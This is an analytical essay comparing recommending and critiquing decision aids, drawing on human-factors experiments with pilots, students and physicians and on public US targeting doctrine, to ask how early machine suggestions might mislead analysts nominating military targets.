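# Recommending versus critiquing designs for decision-support systems, and which suits the nomination of military targets

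## Two kinds of decision aid, and how a target is nominated

A decision aid is software that helps a person decide but leaves the decision to that person. Pilots use them to plan routes, doctors to check prescriptions, and military staffs to choose what to attack. One design, the recommender, proposes a solution before the person has produced one, while the other, the critic, gives objections to the person's own solution. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have compared the two designs because an early proposal can change how a person looks at a problem, and a poor one can change it for the worse.

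The same design choice arises in target nomination, the formal proposal of a person, object or place for attack. Nomination comes before approval, and if a bad proposal is approved, the attack can kill people who have no part in the fighting.

### What goes in and what comes out

A recommender takes only a description of the problem and produces a solution, which the user then accepts, changes or rejects. Expert systems, programs that apply a stored body of specialist knowledge, work this way. According to *Critiquing systems for decision support* (Irandoust, 2006), a survey for Canada's defence research agency, a critic takes both the problem and the user's own solution, and produces a critique of that solution. Irandoust traces the term to Miller, who in 1986 applied it to software that critiques solutions made by people. The most familiar example is the spelling checker, which marks words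 it cannot match in the user's text, though it could not write the text itself.

Some critics, called comparative critics, work out their own solution and report where the person's differs. Others, called analytical critics, test the person's solution against rules without producing one. A comparative critic would become a recommender if its designers put its solution on the screen before the person started work. The two designs can therefore hold identical knowledge and differ only in whether the system or the person presents a solution first.

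Irandoust gives two reasons for letting the person go first. An expert system needs a complete statement of the problem, which nobody can supply in many fields. It also asks users to accept or reject a solution "that they have taken no part in elaborating" and may not fully understand. Irandoust claims that critics can answer both difficulties "in principle", but this is an argument from design, and it would take experiments to show whether people actually decide better with a critic.

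To illustrate the contrast, suppose that years ago analysts recorded a building on the edge of a town as a military storehouse. The soldiers have since left, a clinic has moved in, and nobody has corrected the record.

A recommender that searches the records for storage sites would propose the building to an analyst as a target, with the old label attached. A critic would do nothing until an analyst proposed the building, and would then object if a rule or a newer source, such as a health ministry's list of clinics, conflicted with the proposal.

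The critic has an advantage here only because of that newer source. If it has only the old record, which the analyst who proposed the building was probably reading too, it will find nothing wrong.

### How an aid fails, and how its user fails with it

A decision aid is brittle if it fails in situations its designers did not foresee. If they assumed that the records were up to date, the aid will be brittle wherever buildings have changed hands. It may work well on a thousand other sites, and the screen may look no different when it assesses the clinic.

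Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without looking for evidence against it. The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka introduced the term in the 1990s. Automation bias is a tendency of the user, while brittleness is a property of the software. Harm usually requires both, because a brittle aid does little damage if the user checks every answer, and uncritical acceptance does none while the aid is right.

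Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. An error of commission is following a machine's wrong advice, as when the recommender proposes the clinic as a military store and the analyst nominates it. An error of omission is missing a problem because the machine gave no warning, as when the analyst proposes the building, the critic raises no objection, and the analyst takes that as clearance. Either design can cause either error. An analyst who drops a sound nomination because a critic wrongly objected has followed bad advice, and an analyst who looks only at a recommender's list can miss an important site left off it.

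### A scale with no rung for critics

Engineers often describe automation by its level. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published the best-known scale in 1978, in a study of remotely controlled undersea vehicles. In the wording that later became standard, its ten levels run roughly as follows:

1. The computer gives no help, and the person does everything.
2. The computer offers a full set of options.
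3. The computer narrows the options to a few.
4. The computer suggests one option.
5. The computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. The computer allows the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. The computer acts, then informs the person.
8. The computer acts, and informs the person only on request.
9. The computer acts, and its own program determines whether to inform the person.
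10. The computer decides and acts without regard to the person.

Levels 2 to 5 describe recommenders, each more direct than the last. At level 6 and above, the machine acts unless someone stops it, or acts regardless, so the term "decision aid" no longer fits well.

A critic is hard to place on this list. It gives help, so it does not belong at level 1, but it offers no option before the person has chosen one, which rules out levels 2 to 4 as they stand. The scale ranks systems by how much the machine decides, while a critic differs from a recommender in when the machine helps, which the scale does not cover. An analyst who picks a target unaided and then reads a list of objections has as much authority as one who picks from a machine's shortlist, but the two do quite different work.

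Critics can also take authority away from people, as when the software blocks a nomination until a second officer has answered its objection. No level of the scale describes a machine that can hold up a person's decision. Level 6 describes the reverse, where a person can veto the machine.

In 2000 Sheridan, Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Wickens proposed rating automation separately at four stages: gathering information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. This helps a little to distinguish critics from recommenders, since an analytical critic could be classed under analysis. But a program that analyses the evidence before the analyst has formed a view could still receive the same rating as one that analyses the analyst's finished proposal. A cap on software's level of automation would therefore leave open the choice between a recommender and a critic.

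### From a record to an approved target

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) is a detailed public account of how US forces choose targets when several services fight under one joint force commander. A 2024 edition has replaced it, so some details of current practice may differ. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* covers the same process from the perspective of the air staff, who normally assemble the final target list. Both cover bombing and non-lethal action, such as jamming or cyber operations.

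A proposed target moves through a chain of lists:

| List | What it holds |
|---|---|
| Target development nominations | Entities that meet a basic standard of research and need more |
| Candidate target list | Entities that analysts have researched further but nobody has yet validated |
| Joint target list | Validated targets that forces may engage without special restrictions |
| Restricted target list | Validated targets with limits on what forces may do to them |
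| Target nomination list | Validated targets that one part of the force proposes for a set period |
| Joint integrated prioritized target list | The ranked list that the commander approves |

The work starts with target development. The commander sets objectives, and analysts study the enemy as a set of systems, such as air defence or fuel supply. They break each system into components, then into individual targets, then into the parts that a target cannot function without. Each potential target has an electronic folder of intelligence, planning and legal information. Analysts looking for the enemy's ammunition supply would find the old military store this way, as one entry in a category.

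The Joint Chiefs of Staff define a target as something "that performs a function for the adversary", so a building's use matters more than its appearance. The U.S. Air Force concedes that analysts usually cannot observe a target's function directly, and that they may need speculation and a good deal of inference to reach a plausible conclusion. A store that has become a clinic may look the same from above. Many targets date from before the conflict, and staff confirm them during planning. The Air Force also reports that mismatched versions of the main targeting database forced staff in some theatres to use workarounds to move data between systems. In such a system, a building's label could plausibly be out of date.

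Vetting comes next, and it checks whether the intelligence supports the description of a candidate in its target folder. In the 2018 joint text this step is optional. The commander requests it when a target carries a high risk of mischaracterization or may have both military and civilian uses. The intelligence agencies then give their view, but it does not bind the commander, who may still engage the target. The Joint Chiefs of Staff argue against vetting every target, saying this would strain the agencies and draw effort away from the risky cases. The U.S. Air Force, by contrast, lists vetting among the regular functions of target development.

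The difference could be decisive for the clinic. Saving scarce analysts for doubtful cases is sensible, but it works only if somebody has a doubt, and an old record that nobody has disputed gives no reason for doubt.

During validation, a target validation board or similar body, advised by military lawyers, checks whether an attack would be lawful and would serve the commander's purpose. The U.S. Air Force lists these questions for validation: Is the target consistent with the law of war? Does it meet the commander's objectives? Is it politically or culturally sensitive? What are the likely consequences of collateral damage, and of leaving the target alone? Staff also check candidates against the no-strike list, a register of protected places such as hospitals and schools.

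Legal review may remove the clinic from the target list, but the reviewer applies the law to the facts in the folder. If the folder describes the building as an enemy ammunition store, a careful lawyer could say that forces may attack it and be right about the law. The Air Force expects repeated checks against current intelligence and the protected lists at each successive level. These give the staff several chances to catch the mistake, but the chances are not independent if every check relies on the same unrevised entry.

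Validated targets then go forward for nomination. Doctrine uses the word for two steps. Analysts "nominate" an entity for research at the start, and commanders later nominate validated targets for action in a particular period, often a day's air operations. Target nomination as defined above is the later step. Land, sea, air and special operations commanders can nominate targets, as can national agencies and the joint commander's staff.

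The air staff normally merge these nominations into one ranked draft list. Representatives of each part of the force should come to the coordination meeting ready to justify their choices, because the list usually holds more targets than the available aircraft and weapons can reach. Staff draw a "cut line" where they expect resources to run out. The joint force commander, or the commander's delegate, then approves the list. Some sensitive targets, including those with a high probability of collateral damage, go up to the Secretary of Defense or the President.

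Approval does not guarantee a strike, because staff still have to match weapons to targets and complete a collateral damage estimation, the staged procedure for predicting harm to civilians and civilian objects from a planned strike. A target below the cut line can still be struck.

In much of this process, people already do what a critic would do, as other analysts, lawyers and boards look for reasons to object to the targets that analysts propose. A recommender would fit most naturally in target development, where the proposals originate. A critic could be used to test a proposal before it reaches the human reviewers or while they review it.

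### Targets planned in advance and targets found during operations

The steps above describe deliberate targeting, in which staff have time to put a target into a plan. Some deliberate targets have a scheduled time of attack. Others are "on call", meaning the planning is complete and the commander waits for the target to appear.

Dynamic targeting deals with targets that staff identify too late to include in the plan, or that they did not select for the current cycle. It usually takes place during the 24-hour period of operations already under way. Crews and staff find a possible target, fix its position, track it, choose a response, engage it and assess the result. The Joint Chiefs of Staff require the same general standards of diligence as in deliberate targeting, but accept that staff might not describe the target in the same detail before the attack. The U.S. Air Force says that compressed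 decisions bring more risk because there is less time to coordinate.

The Air Force calls it a mistake to assume that buildings are deliberate targets and vehicles dynamic ones, and the clinic shows why. Suppose the building was validated under its old label, ammunition store, and then sat on the joint target list for months, always below the cut line. One afternoon a drone crew sees trucks unloading crates at the door. The crates hold medical supplies, but the activity seems to fit the label. In doctrine's terms the building is now an "unscheduled" target, known and listed but not part of the day's plan, and staff may take it up through dynamic targeting. They would have less time than the original analysts had to ask what the building is for, and the question would appear to be settled already because the entry was validated.

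## What pilots did when the computer suggested a poor route

In *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) tested whether an early proposal makes a question look settled. They had 30 airline pilots use a computer to plan routes around thunderstorms. The computer's route was sound in three of the four cases. They chose the remaining case because the computer's route ran between two severe storms.

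En-route flight planning means changing an aircraft's route after take-off. Crews do it often, because storms move, airports close and passengers fall ill. A good new route keeps clear of bad weather without wasting much fuel or time. The crew has to choose it using a forecast that may be wrong.

### Three versions of one planning tool

The researchers built a tool with two screens. One showed a map of the United States with the current weather and a forecast for an hour ahead. The other listed each leg of a route with its expected turbulence, and gave totals for fuel, time and distance. There were three versions:

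- **Sketching.** The pilot built a route by clicking on one navigational fix after another (fixes are the named points that airways connect). The computer worked out altitudes, arrival time and remaining fuel, but never proposed a route.
- **Request.** The pilot could still sketch, but could also set limits on turbulence and precipitation and ask the computer for the shortest route within them.
- **Automatic.** The pilot had both of those tools, and the computer also displayed a route of its own as soon as the case began. By default it looked for a route with no predicted turbulence or precipitation at all.

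The automatic version always acted as a recommender, and the request version did so whenever a pilot asked for a route before drawing his own.

Ten pilots, assigned at random, used each version. All 30 were men from eight major airlines, with an average of 9,300 hours of commercial flying. Each session lasted about three hours, half of it training, and the pilots talked through their reasoning as they worked. They all had the same four cases in the same order. The experimenter also told pilots using the automatic version that they could accept the computer's route, keep the original one or develop their own.

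The table shows how many of the ten pilots using each version made the choice named on the left.

| Case and choice | Sketching | Request | Automatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: flew the computer's northern route | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| 2: went north, the efficient side | 6 | 9 | 10 |
| 3: flew the computer's poor eastern route | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 4: went north, as the computer suggested | 5 | 5 | 7 |

### Two storms in which the computer chose well

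In Case 1, a line of thunderstorms blocked a flight from Portland to Northbrook, Illinois. The storms reached 37,000 feet and the aircraft could climb only to 33,000, so it had to go around them. All 30 pilots went north. The computer's route turned close around the edge of the storm. Nine of the ten pilots who could request a route from the computer flew it, as did nine of the ten who received it automatically. Only two of the ten who sketched their own routes flew the same route, while six chose a path farther north that left more room if the storm spread.

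That is a big difference for such small groups, and Layton and colleagues put the probability of one at least as large arising by chance at under 0.004. But they regard both the tighter route and the wider ones as reasonable, so Case 1 shows that the tool changed what pilots did, not that it made them do worse. Sketching had a drawback here too, since two of the sketchers burned extra fuel by leaving their original route later than they could have.

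Case 2 was a flight from Oakland to Joliet, Illinois, with storms ahead and plausible detours to the north and south. The southern detour had headwinds, but it was tempting because the storm on that side looked smaller. Four of the ten sketchers went south, and their routes used about 3% more fuel and took about 8 minutes longer. All but one of the 20 pilots who could get a route from the computer went north.

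Three of the sketchers never opened the wind map, so they never learned about the headwinds. Seven of the ten pilots in the request version did not open it either, yet nine of the ten ended up on the better side because the computer's route went there. This illustrates the case for recommenders. The computer could search hundreds of possible paths, which a pilot could not do by hand, and a pilot who overlooked something relevant still got a good answer.

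### The storm in which it chose badly

Case 3 was harder. Scattered thunderstorms, some with tops at 43,000 feet, lay between Cheyenne and San Antonio, and both detours had problems. If the pilot ruled out all turbulence and precipitation, the computer proposed going east. If he allowed light amounts of both, it proposed going west.

The eastern route passed between two large, severe storms and very close to the forecast position of an intense one. Summer storms in Texas are volatile, and these two might have merged. The computer did not account for that possibility because it treated the forecast as certain. This is brittleness as defined earlier, except that the researchers knew about the flaw and chose the case, built from real weather data, to expose it. Because the automatic version used the strict limits by default, all ten of its pilots saw the eastern route first.

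Four of them flew the poor route, as did three of the ten pilots in the request version and one of the ten sketchers. *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, a longer account of the experiment by Smith, McCoy and colleagues, describes the same result as one of the designs causing "four times as many pilots" to accept a poor change of route. The ratio is correct, but it compares four pilots with one.

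The debriefings suggest that the pilots and the researchers did not simply have different views of acceptable risk. In these sessions, the experimenters asked each pilot to judge the full range of possible routes, including any he had not explored. According to *Enroute Flight Planning* (Smith and McCoy, 1991), a progress report on the project, the four pilots in the automatic version then concluded that the route they had picked was very poor. They had the knowledge to reject it but had not used that knowledge when they chose.

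One pilot whom Layton and colleagues describe in detail shows how this could happen. Before looking at the weather, he compared the computer's route with the original on fuel, time and turbulence. He then drew his own western route, but dropped that route when he found moderate turbulence forecast along its last third. He went back to the eastern route, though he said in the debriefing that he preferred the west.

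Nine of the ten sketchers avoided the eastern route, but not all the sketchers did well. Two each made six attempts at a route before settling on one. Another went east around the entire storm system, which would have burned 24% more fuel than the more reasonable western route. The table counts him as a success because he kept out of the gap between the storms.

The one sketcher who took the eastern route chose it without any suggestion. He had zoomed in on the area around Denver and saw storms forecast just south of Pueblo, so he turned east. The current weather map, which was the right one to use so early in the flight, showed no storms there. From then on he considered only which fix to fly to next, and each choice was sensible on its own. He never went back to consider whether east was the better side, and in the debriefing he too said that west was clearly preferable.

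### Why "overreliance" does not explain it

Layton and colleagues reject the explanation that the pilots trusted the computer too much. They consider it "too shallow" to guide a designer, and offer a more specific one.

In Case 1, pilots drawing their own routes reached a fix partway around the storm where they had to choose between continuing along the north side and starting to turn south towards their destination. To choose, they had to zoom in on that part of the map. The close view showed how near the southward leg ran to the edge of the forecast storm, which led them to wonder what would happen if the forecast was wrong. One said he wanted to see "how much further north we could go".

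Pilots given a finished route did not have to make that decision. Eighteen of the 20 in the other two versions looked at the computer's route on the national map, often without displaying the airways, and concluded that it looked fine, as it did at that scale. On this account, drawing the route one leg at a time made the sketchers look at the place where the forecast mattered most, while the other pilots could accept a complete route without doing so. The sketchers were not more suspicious by temperament.

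If that is right, warning pilots to be more sceptical of the computer might achieve little, because they would still be looking at the wrong scale. The researchers had predicted in general terms that automatic suggestions would make pilots think less about uncertain forecasts, but they did not foresee that this would happen in Case 1. They admit that, as designers, they had behaved much like the pilots who used the automatic version.

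Case 3 needs a further explanation, because the pilots in the automatic version made the most bad choices even though they also explored the most, measured by how many worked out detailed routes on more than one side of the weather. Nine of the ten did so, compared with five of the sketchers and three of the pilots in the request version.

Several of the pilots rejected the western route solely because it had moderate turbulence near the end. The psychologist Amos Tversky had described this kind of shortcut in 1972 as elimination by aspects, in which a person discards an option for failing on a single feature without weighing it as a whole against the others. These pilots had no third option in view, so they were left with the computer's route, the eastern one. They did not consider whether the gap between the storms on that route would still be there when they arrived.

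This only partly fits the idea of automation bias, because these pilots did look hard for evidence, though mostly for evidence against the alternative.

The same thing could happen with the clinic that the records still list as a storehouse. An analyst who sees the storehouse proposed first might open files on several other sites, find a defect in each, and nominate the storehouse without checking how old its record was. A supervisor who counted the files opened would mistake this for careful work.

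The explanation has two weaknesses. The researchers inferred it from what pilots said aloud and where they clicked, and did not test it directly, which they could have done by showing some pilots the computer's route with the map already zoomed in. It is also hard to reconcile with the sketcher who turned east at Pueblo. He drew his route leg by leg and looked closely at the map, which, according to the theory, should have helped him, but the close view misled him. Layton and colleagues acknowledge that people who stay involved make errors too, so they call it too simplistic to advise designers to avoid excessive automation and keep the person involved.

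### How much weight the counts can bear

Layton and colleagues report significance tests for many of their comparisons, but not for the final choices in Case 3. Fisher's exact test, which suits small groups, gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.30 for the difference between one of ten pilots and four of ten. If the two versions were equally likely to lead pilots east, a difference at least this large would still occur about 30% of the time.

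That does not show that the suggestion was harmless, because the experiment was too small to tell. With one bad choice among the ten sketchers, seven of the ten pilots in the automatic version would have had to fly east for the same test to give a p-value below the customary 0.05. The 40% figure is also imprecise, since the 95% confidence interval around four in ten runs from about 12% to 74%.

Another comparison is between the sketchers and all 20 pilots who could get a route from the computer. In Case 3, one of the ten sketchers made a bad choice, against seven of the 20 (p ≈ 0.21). In Case 2, four of the ten sketchers made an inefficient choice, against one of the 20 (p ≈ 0.03). Groupings made after the fact deserve some suspicion, but on these numbers the study has better evidence that going without suggestions wasted fuel than that having them led pilots into danger. Danger is the more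 serious problem, though, and a designer might reasonably act on weaker evidence of it.

The count for the request group is hard to explain. In December 1991, with 27 of the 30 pilots tested, Smith and McCoy reported that four of ten pilots in the automatic version, one of seven sketchers, and none of nine pilots in the request version had chosen the eastern route. The final count for the request version was three of ten. One more pilot could add at most one to the count, so either the researchers reclassified some of the routes or one of the counts is wrong. The 1994 paper does not mention the change.

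The difference between the early and final counts matters because the request group is the only check on whether timing affected pilots' choices. In the early count, pilots chose badly when the computer volunteered its route but never when they had to ask for it, which would be a strong argument against volunteering. In the final count, the two versions differ by only one pilot. The final count should take precedence because it is complete and published, and it gives little reason to think that showing the route unprompted caused the poor choices.

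The fixed order of the cases may have influenced the result too. Before Case 3, pilots using the automatic version had twice seen the computer propose a good route, so some may have expected another. This makes it harder to tell how much of the effect came from the suggestion itself. The order is fairly realistic, though, because an aid that is usually wrong would not stay in use for long.

Case 4 did not strengthen the result. An isolated storm near Dallas lay on the route of a flight from Albuquerque to New Orleans. The computer suggested passing to the north, which was slightly quicker. But the storm was drifting north-east, and pilots' rule of thumb is to pass a storm on its upwind side, here the south. The southern route used about 2% more fuel and took 3 minutes longer. Seven of the ten pilots using the automatic version went north, compared with five of ten in each of the other two,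 a difference that could easily be chance. Layton and colleagues suggest that the design mattered less here because there were far fewer plausible routes to search.

In Case 4, a third of all the pilots thought the southern route was worth the extra fuel, and the researchers saw no objective way to say who was right. They concluded that pilots should always be able to draw their own routes, even if the computer also suggests some.

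The evidence that a poor suggestion led to poor decisions comes from one case, chosen for the purpose, and from a difference of three pilots. The debriefings, in which experienced pilots condemned their own choices, strengthen that evidence, as does the large shift in Case 1, where there is little doubt that the version of the tool changed the routes. The study establishes fairly well that an early suggestion can change how experts examine a problem, but it provides much less evidence about how often a bad one would mislead them.

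### The same test with airline dispatchers

Pilots plan flights together with dispatchers, who work for the airline on the ground. *Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning* (Layton, McCoy and colleagues, 1993) reports the same experiment with 27 dispatchers. The researchers wanted to know when a computer's suggestions improved or worsened the dispatchers' planning, and how their thinking changed.

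Smith, McCoy and Layton (1997), in *Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems*, analysed both groups, a total of 57 people. They concluded that a suggestion shown early in a person's evaluation of a problem can significantly affect how that person assesses the situation and judges the alternatives. They questioned the usual "safety valve" for brittle software, which is to leave the final decision to a person with the expertise to catch its failures. This safeguard is weaker than it looks if the software's suggestion also shapes how that person sees the situation.

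The dispatchers are a worthwhile addition because they belong to a different profession and plan routes for a living. But the joint analysis reuses the pilots whose results were published in 1994, so it is not a third experiment. Both groups also used the same tool on the same test, so the results from these 57 people cannot show whether the effect depends on something peculiar to this tool or these storms. Answering that requires evidence on the effects of wrong advice in other tasks.

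### No version contained a critic

The study did not test whether critiquing works. The sketching version came closest to a critic, because it took the pilot's own route and returned figures for fuel, time and turbulence, but it raised no objections. A pilot who drew a route between two severe storms got the same kinds of figures as one who avoided them, with no warning. The study therefore compares suggestions with no suggestions, and if the sketchers did avoid the eastern route more often, it was not because of a critic. Smith and other colleagues later tested a critic for blood-bank work.

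Layton and colleagues suggested an alert to warn the pilot when a route might run too close to a developing problem. The alert would be an analytical critic if it checked routes that pilots had drawn themselves. They also suggested that the computer display the best route on each side of a storm and leave the choice to the pilot, who would have to look at the weather to decide. They warned that pilots might fixate on whatever set of routes the computer offered and miss a better one. The experiment tested neither the alert nor the display of alternative routes.

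More recent work on cockpit aids has explored the idea that help should come before a recommendation. *Beyond Recommendations* (2024) compares two ways of helping a pilot choose an airport for an emergency landing. In one, the computer recommends an airport once something has gone wrong, and the pilot has to reason backward from that answer. In the other, the computer helps the pilot evaluate the surrounding airports throughout the flight, so the pilot already understands the options when an emergency comes. The second design shares critics' aim of getting the person to look at the problem before seeing an answer, although it isn't a critic either.

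A critic that ran on the same program would not have helped in Case 3, because it would have found nothing wrong with the eastern route. It would have had the same problem as a critic with only the old record of the clinic. A comparative critic using the program's strict default limits might have done worse. It would have worked out the eastern route as its own solution and objected when a pilot chose the better route west.

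If designers knew to write a rule against flying through narrow gaps between growing storms, they could build it into the route finder just as well as into a critic, and the bad suggestion would never appear. Neither design can include a rule for a case that nobody foresaw, so any advantage the critic has there must come from the order of work. The pilot has to study the weather before the critic approves the eastern route or objects to the western one, so he may already have his own reasons to disagree with the critic.

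## Whether wrong recommendations do the same harm in other tasks

In experiments outside route planning, people received wrong advice about gauges, ice on aircraft, enemy units and mammograms. Many of these experiments also measured how much people gained when the advice was right. To judge recommenders fairly, we need to know both the harm from wrong advice and the gain from right advice, because a recommender that sometimes misleads people may still leave them better off on average.

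### Missed events and wrong prompts

Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students did a simplified flying task. They had to keep a symbol on a moving target with a joystick while pressing the correct button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map or a gauge entered its red zone. Half of them had a monitoring aid that announced these events and recommended a response.

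The aid worked properly on 88 of 100 events. It gave no prompt on six and a wrong prompt on another six. Skitka had told the students that the aid could fail in both ways but that the gauges and the map were always right, so a student who checked them could have caught all 12 failures.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), while those without it missed 0.18 (3%). The 3% slightly understates the misses, because Skitka counted any button press, even a wrong one, as noticing the event. But she scored both groups the same way, and the gap is very large. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong prompts (65%), and only one student followed none.

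The students did not think the aid was infallible. On average they put its accuracy at about 82%, below the true figure of 94% for both announcing events and recommending the right response. However, students who agreed that the aid let them offload responsibility tended to make more errors of omission and commission.

Skitka then compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs. The pairs missed about as many unannounced events as the students working alone, though the second student in each pair also had multiplication problems to do. This is a mild warning against assuming that a second reviewer will catch what the first missed.

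The aid still helped overall. Students who had it responded correctly to an average of 88.67 of the 100 events, compared with 83.68 for students without it. Skitka's averages imply that students with the aid got about 11 more events right where it worked and about six fewer where it failed.

### Describing the situation or recommending an action

An aid can give people information without recommending what to do. Sarter and Schroeder (2001), in *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, compared this approach with recommending an action, using the case of ice on aircraft. Ice can cause a stall by forming on the wings or on the tailplane, the small horizontal surface at the back. The two kinds of stall require nearly opposite recoveries, so a pilot who confuses them can make things worse.

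Twenty-seven commercial pilots each flew 20 landing approaches in a simulator, 16 of them with ice. Nine pilots had no aid, nine had a status display that showed where the ice was, and nine had a command display that recommended a response. The information was right 70% of the time.

Both displays helped pilots when they were right, but when they were wrong, pilots did worse than those who had no aid. Performance suffered most with the command display and in icing conditions the pilots did not know well. A wrong status display can also mislead a pilot, but the pilot still has to work out a response from the location of the ice, and may notice while doing so that the aircraft isn't behaving as the display suggests.

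Bragg, Basar and colleagues, including Sarter (2002), report that pilots' stall rate in the same experiment was 30% without an aid, 18% when the aid's information was right and 89% when it was wrong. They think a pilot who must respond at once may be better off with a command display, even at the risk of a wrong command. They favour status displays where there is more time or where a wrong action would have very severe consequences. Both conditions usually apply to targets planned in advance.

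Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) used a task closer to targeting. Participants looked at a map of enemy and friendly units, identified the most dangerous enemy unit and chose a friendly unit to attack it. The aid took one of four forms:

- an unranked list of possible pairings, with facts such as the distance between units
- a ranked list of all the pairings
- the top three pairings
- the single best pairing

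The last three correspond roughly to levels 2, 3 and 4 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale. The aid's recommendations were right either 80% or 60% of the time.

*Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems* (Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo, 2007) summarises the results. Correct advice improved accuracy, most of all when the aid named a single best pairing, and correct recommendations also made decisions faster. When the advice was wrong, accuracy dropped sharply with all three kinds of recommendation but not with the unranked list. Crocoll and Coury (1990) found something similar in an air-defence task, where an imperfect aid did more harm if it recommended an identification than if it only gave information about the aircraft.

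Showing pilots the best route on each side of a storm might work if the display did not indicate which route was better. But ranked lists did not protect Rovira's participants from the effects of wrong recommendations, whether the lists showed three options or all of them.

The drop was also larger when the aid was right 80% of the time than when it was right 60% of the time. Parasuraman and colleagues attribute this to over-reliance, since people who rarely see an aid fail have less reason to check it. A more reliable recommender makes fewer wrong recommendations, but people may therefore be more likely to accept each one.

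The US Navy faced the same choice between a plain list and a ranked one when it planned a version of the Tomahawk cruise missile that operators could redirect in flight. If a new target appeared, an operator might have to choose among up to 128 missiles. In *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, Cummings and Guerlain tested a paper mock-up on 64 students after about an hour and a half of training. A printed table listed the missiles that could reach the new target and the time left to redirect each one. Each student did one trial with the plain table and one with shaded circles ranking three candidate missiles. For half the students the ranking was wrong, because they had intelligence that the ranking program could not take into account.

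Students decided faster with the ranking (p < 0.001), but it made no clear difference to their overall accuracy (p = 0.22). They made more mistakes when the ranking was wrong than when it was right (p = 0.024), but this comparison is hard to interpret. The p-value comes from McNemar's test, which compares two answers from the same person. Each student did only one trial with a ranking, so different students saw the right and wrong rankings. The students with the wrong ranking may also have had a harder problem, since they had to work out how the intelligence changed the answer.

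Cummings and Guerlain left the ranking out of the next prototype. They kept the part of the software that ruled out unsuitable missiles, a task that would be tedious by hand. The decision was cautious and based on modest evidence. It also concerned which missile to use against a target that someone else had already chosen, which is a narrower question than whether to nominate the target.

### Doctors and wrong advice

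Students might accept wrong advice more easily than professionals working in their own field. *Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists graded mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

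Inexperienced radiologists graded 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists did about as well when the suggestion was right (82%) and better when it was wrong (46%). We can't tell from these figures how accurate either group would have been without suggestions. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that in a study of 223 health professionals, wrong AI advice made them significantly less accurate than they were unaided.

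The harm may depend little on whether the advice comes from a machine. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment in which people wrote all of the advice, but Gaube and colleagues labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Inaccurate advice reduced accuracy whether or not it was labelled as AI advice. An early proposal from a colleague could presumably mislead an analyst in the same way.

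Language models, a newer source of advice, can produce a fluent argument for a wrong answer. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial from 2025, compared doctors who received some erroneous recommendations from a model with doctors who received only error-free ones. Although the doctors had training in AI and could choose whether to use the model, those who received the erroneous recommendations made less accurate diagnoses.

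Other recent studies used the mistakes that models make on their own. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology physicians each answered 16 questions, saw a language model's answers with cited sources, and then answered again. The model was not a pure recommender, because the physicians answered first. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, with 37 physicians improving and one getting worse.

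In 48 cases a physician had the right answer and the model had the wrong one. Physicians gave up the right answer in 15 of the 23 cases where they thought at least one cited source supported the model's answer, but in only 2 of the 25 where they thought none did. The study did not assign physicians to these two conditions at random, and some may have judged the sources more favorably because the answer had already persuaded them. The result is still worrying for targeting, because a recommender that proposed the clinic as a storehouse would cite the old record as its source.

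Chanda and colleagues used answers from Llama-4 Scout, a fairly weak model. With GPT-5 in its place, the same system answered 93% of a larger set of dermatology questions correctly. Stronger models would have given the physicians wrong advice less often, although the targeting experiment suggests that the physicians might have checked that advice less carefully.

The size of the effect varies widely. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts judged tissue samples with help from an AI system. In 560 assessments, they abandoned a correct judgement for a wrong one 38 times, or about 7%, and corrected a mistake 29 times. The 560 include assessments in which the AI was right, so the experts must have accepted more than 7% of its wrong suggestions. Even so, they seem to have been much harder to mislead than the radiologists.

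At the other extreme, *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, published in October 2025, reports that physicians' answers often failed to improve, or got worse, after a biased response from a model. The odds ratio was about 46, but its 95% confidence interval runs from 6 to nearly 5,900, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

The pattern from the pilot study holds for professionals and for language models in that wrong advice draws some people away from answers they would otherwise have got right. How many people it affects depends heavily on the task and on how the advice looks.

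### How reliable a recommender has to be

Whether a recommender helps on average depends on four quantities. Let r be its reliability, meaning the share of cases in which its advice is right. Let u be people's accuracy without it, c their accuracy when its advice is right, and w their accuracy when its advice is wrong. Their average accuracy with the recommender is then

rc + (1 − r)w

This is higher than u only if

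r > (u − w) / (c − w)

Suppose people are right 80% of the time alone, 95% of the time with right advice and 50% of the time with wrong advice. The break-even reliability, above which a recommender improves their accuracy, is (0.80 − 0.50) / (0.95 − 0.50), or about 0.67. With a recommender that is right 80% of the time, people would be right 86% of the time. With one that is right 60% of the time, they would be right 77% of the time, which is worse than working alone.

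The break-even point here is lower than the people's own accuracy. A recommender that is right 70% of the time would raise their accuracy from 80% to 81.5%, because they reject half of its wrong advice. This is a point in favour of recommenders that is easy to miss if one looks only at what happens when they fail.

Two of the experiments have enough data to try the formula. Skitka's averages give a break-even point of about 0.77, below her aid's reliability of 0.88. In the icing study, if success means not stalling, u is 0.70, c is 0.82 and w is 0.11. The break-even point is then 0.83, well above the aid's reliability of 0.70. At that reliability, pilots would stall about 39% of the time, compared with 30% without the aid. This calculation is rough because the stall rates may not come from an even mix of wing and tailplane ice.

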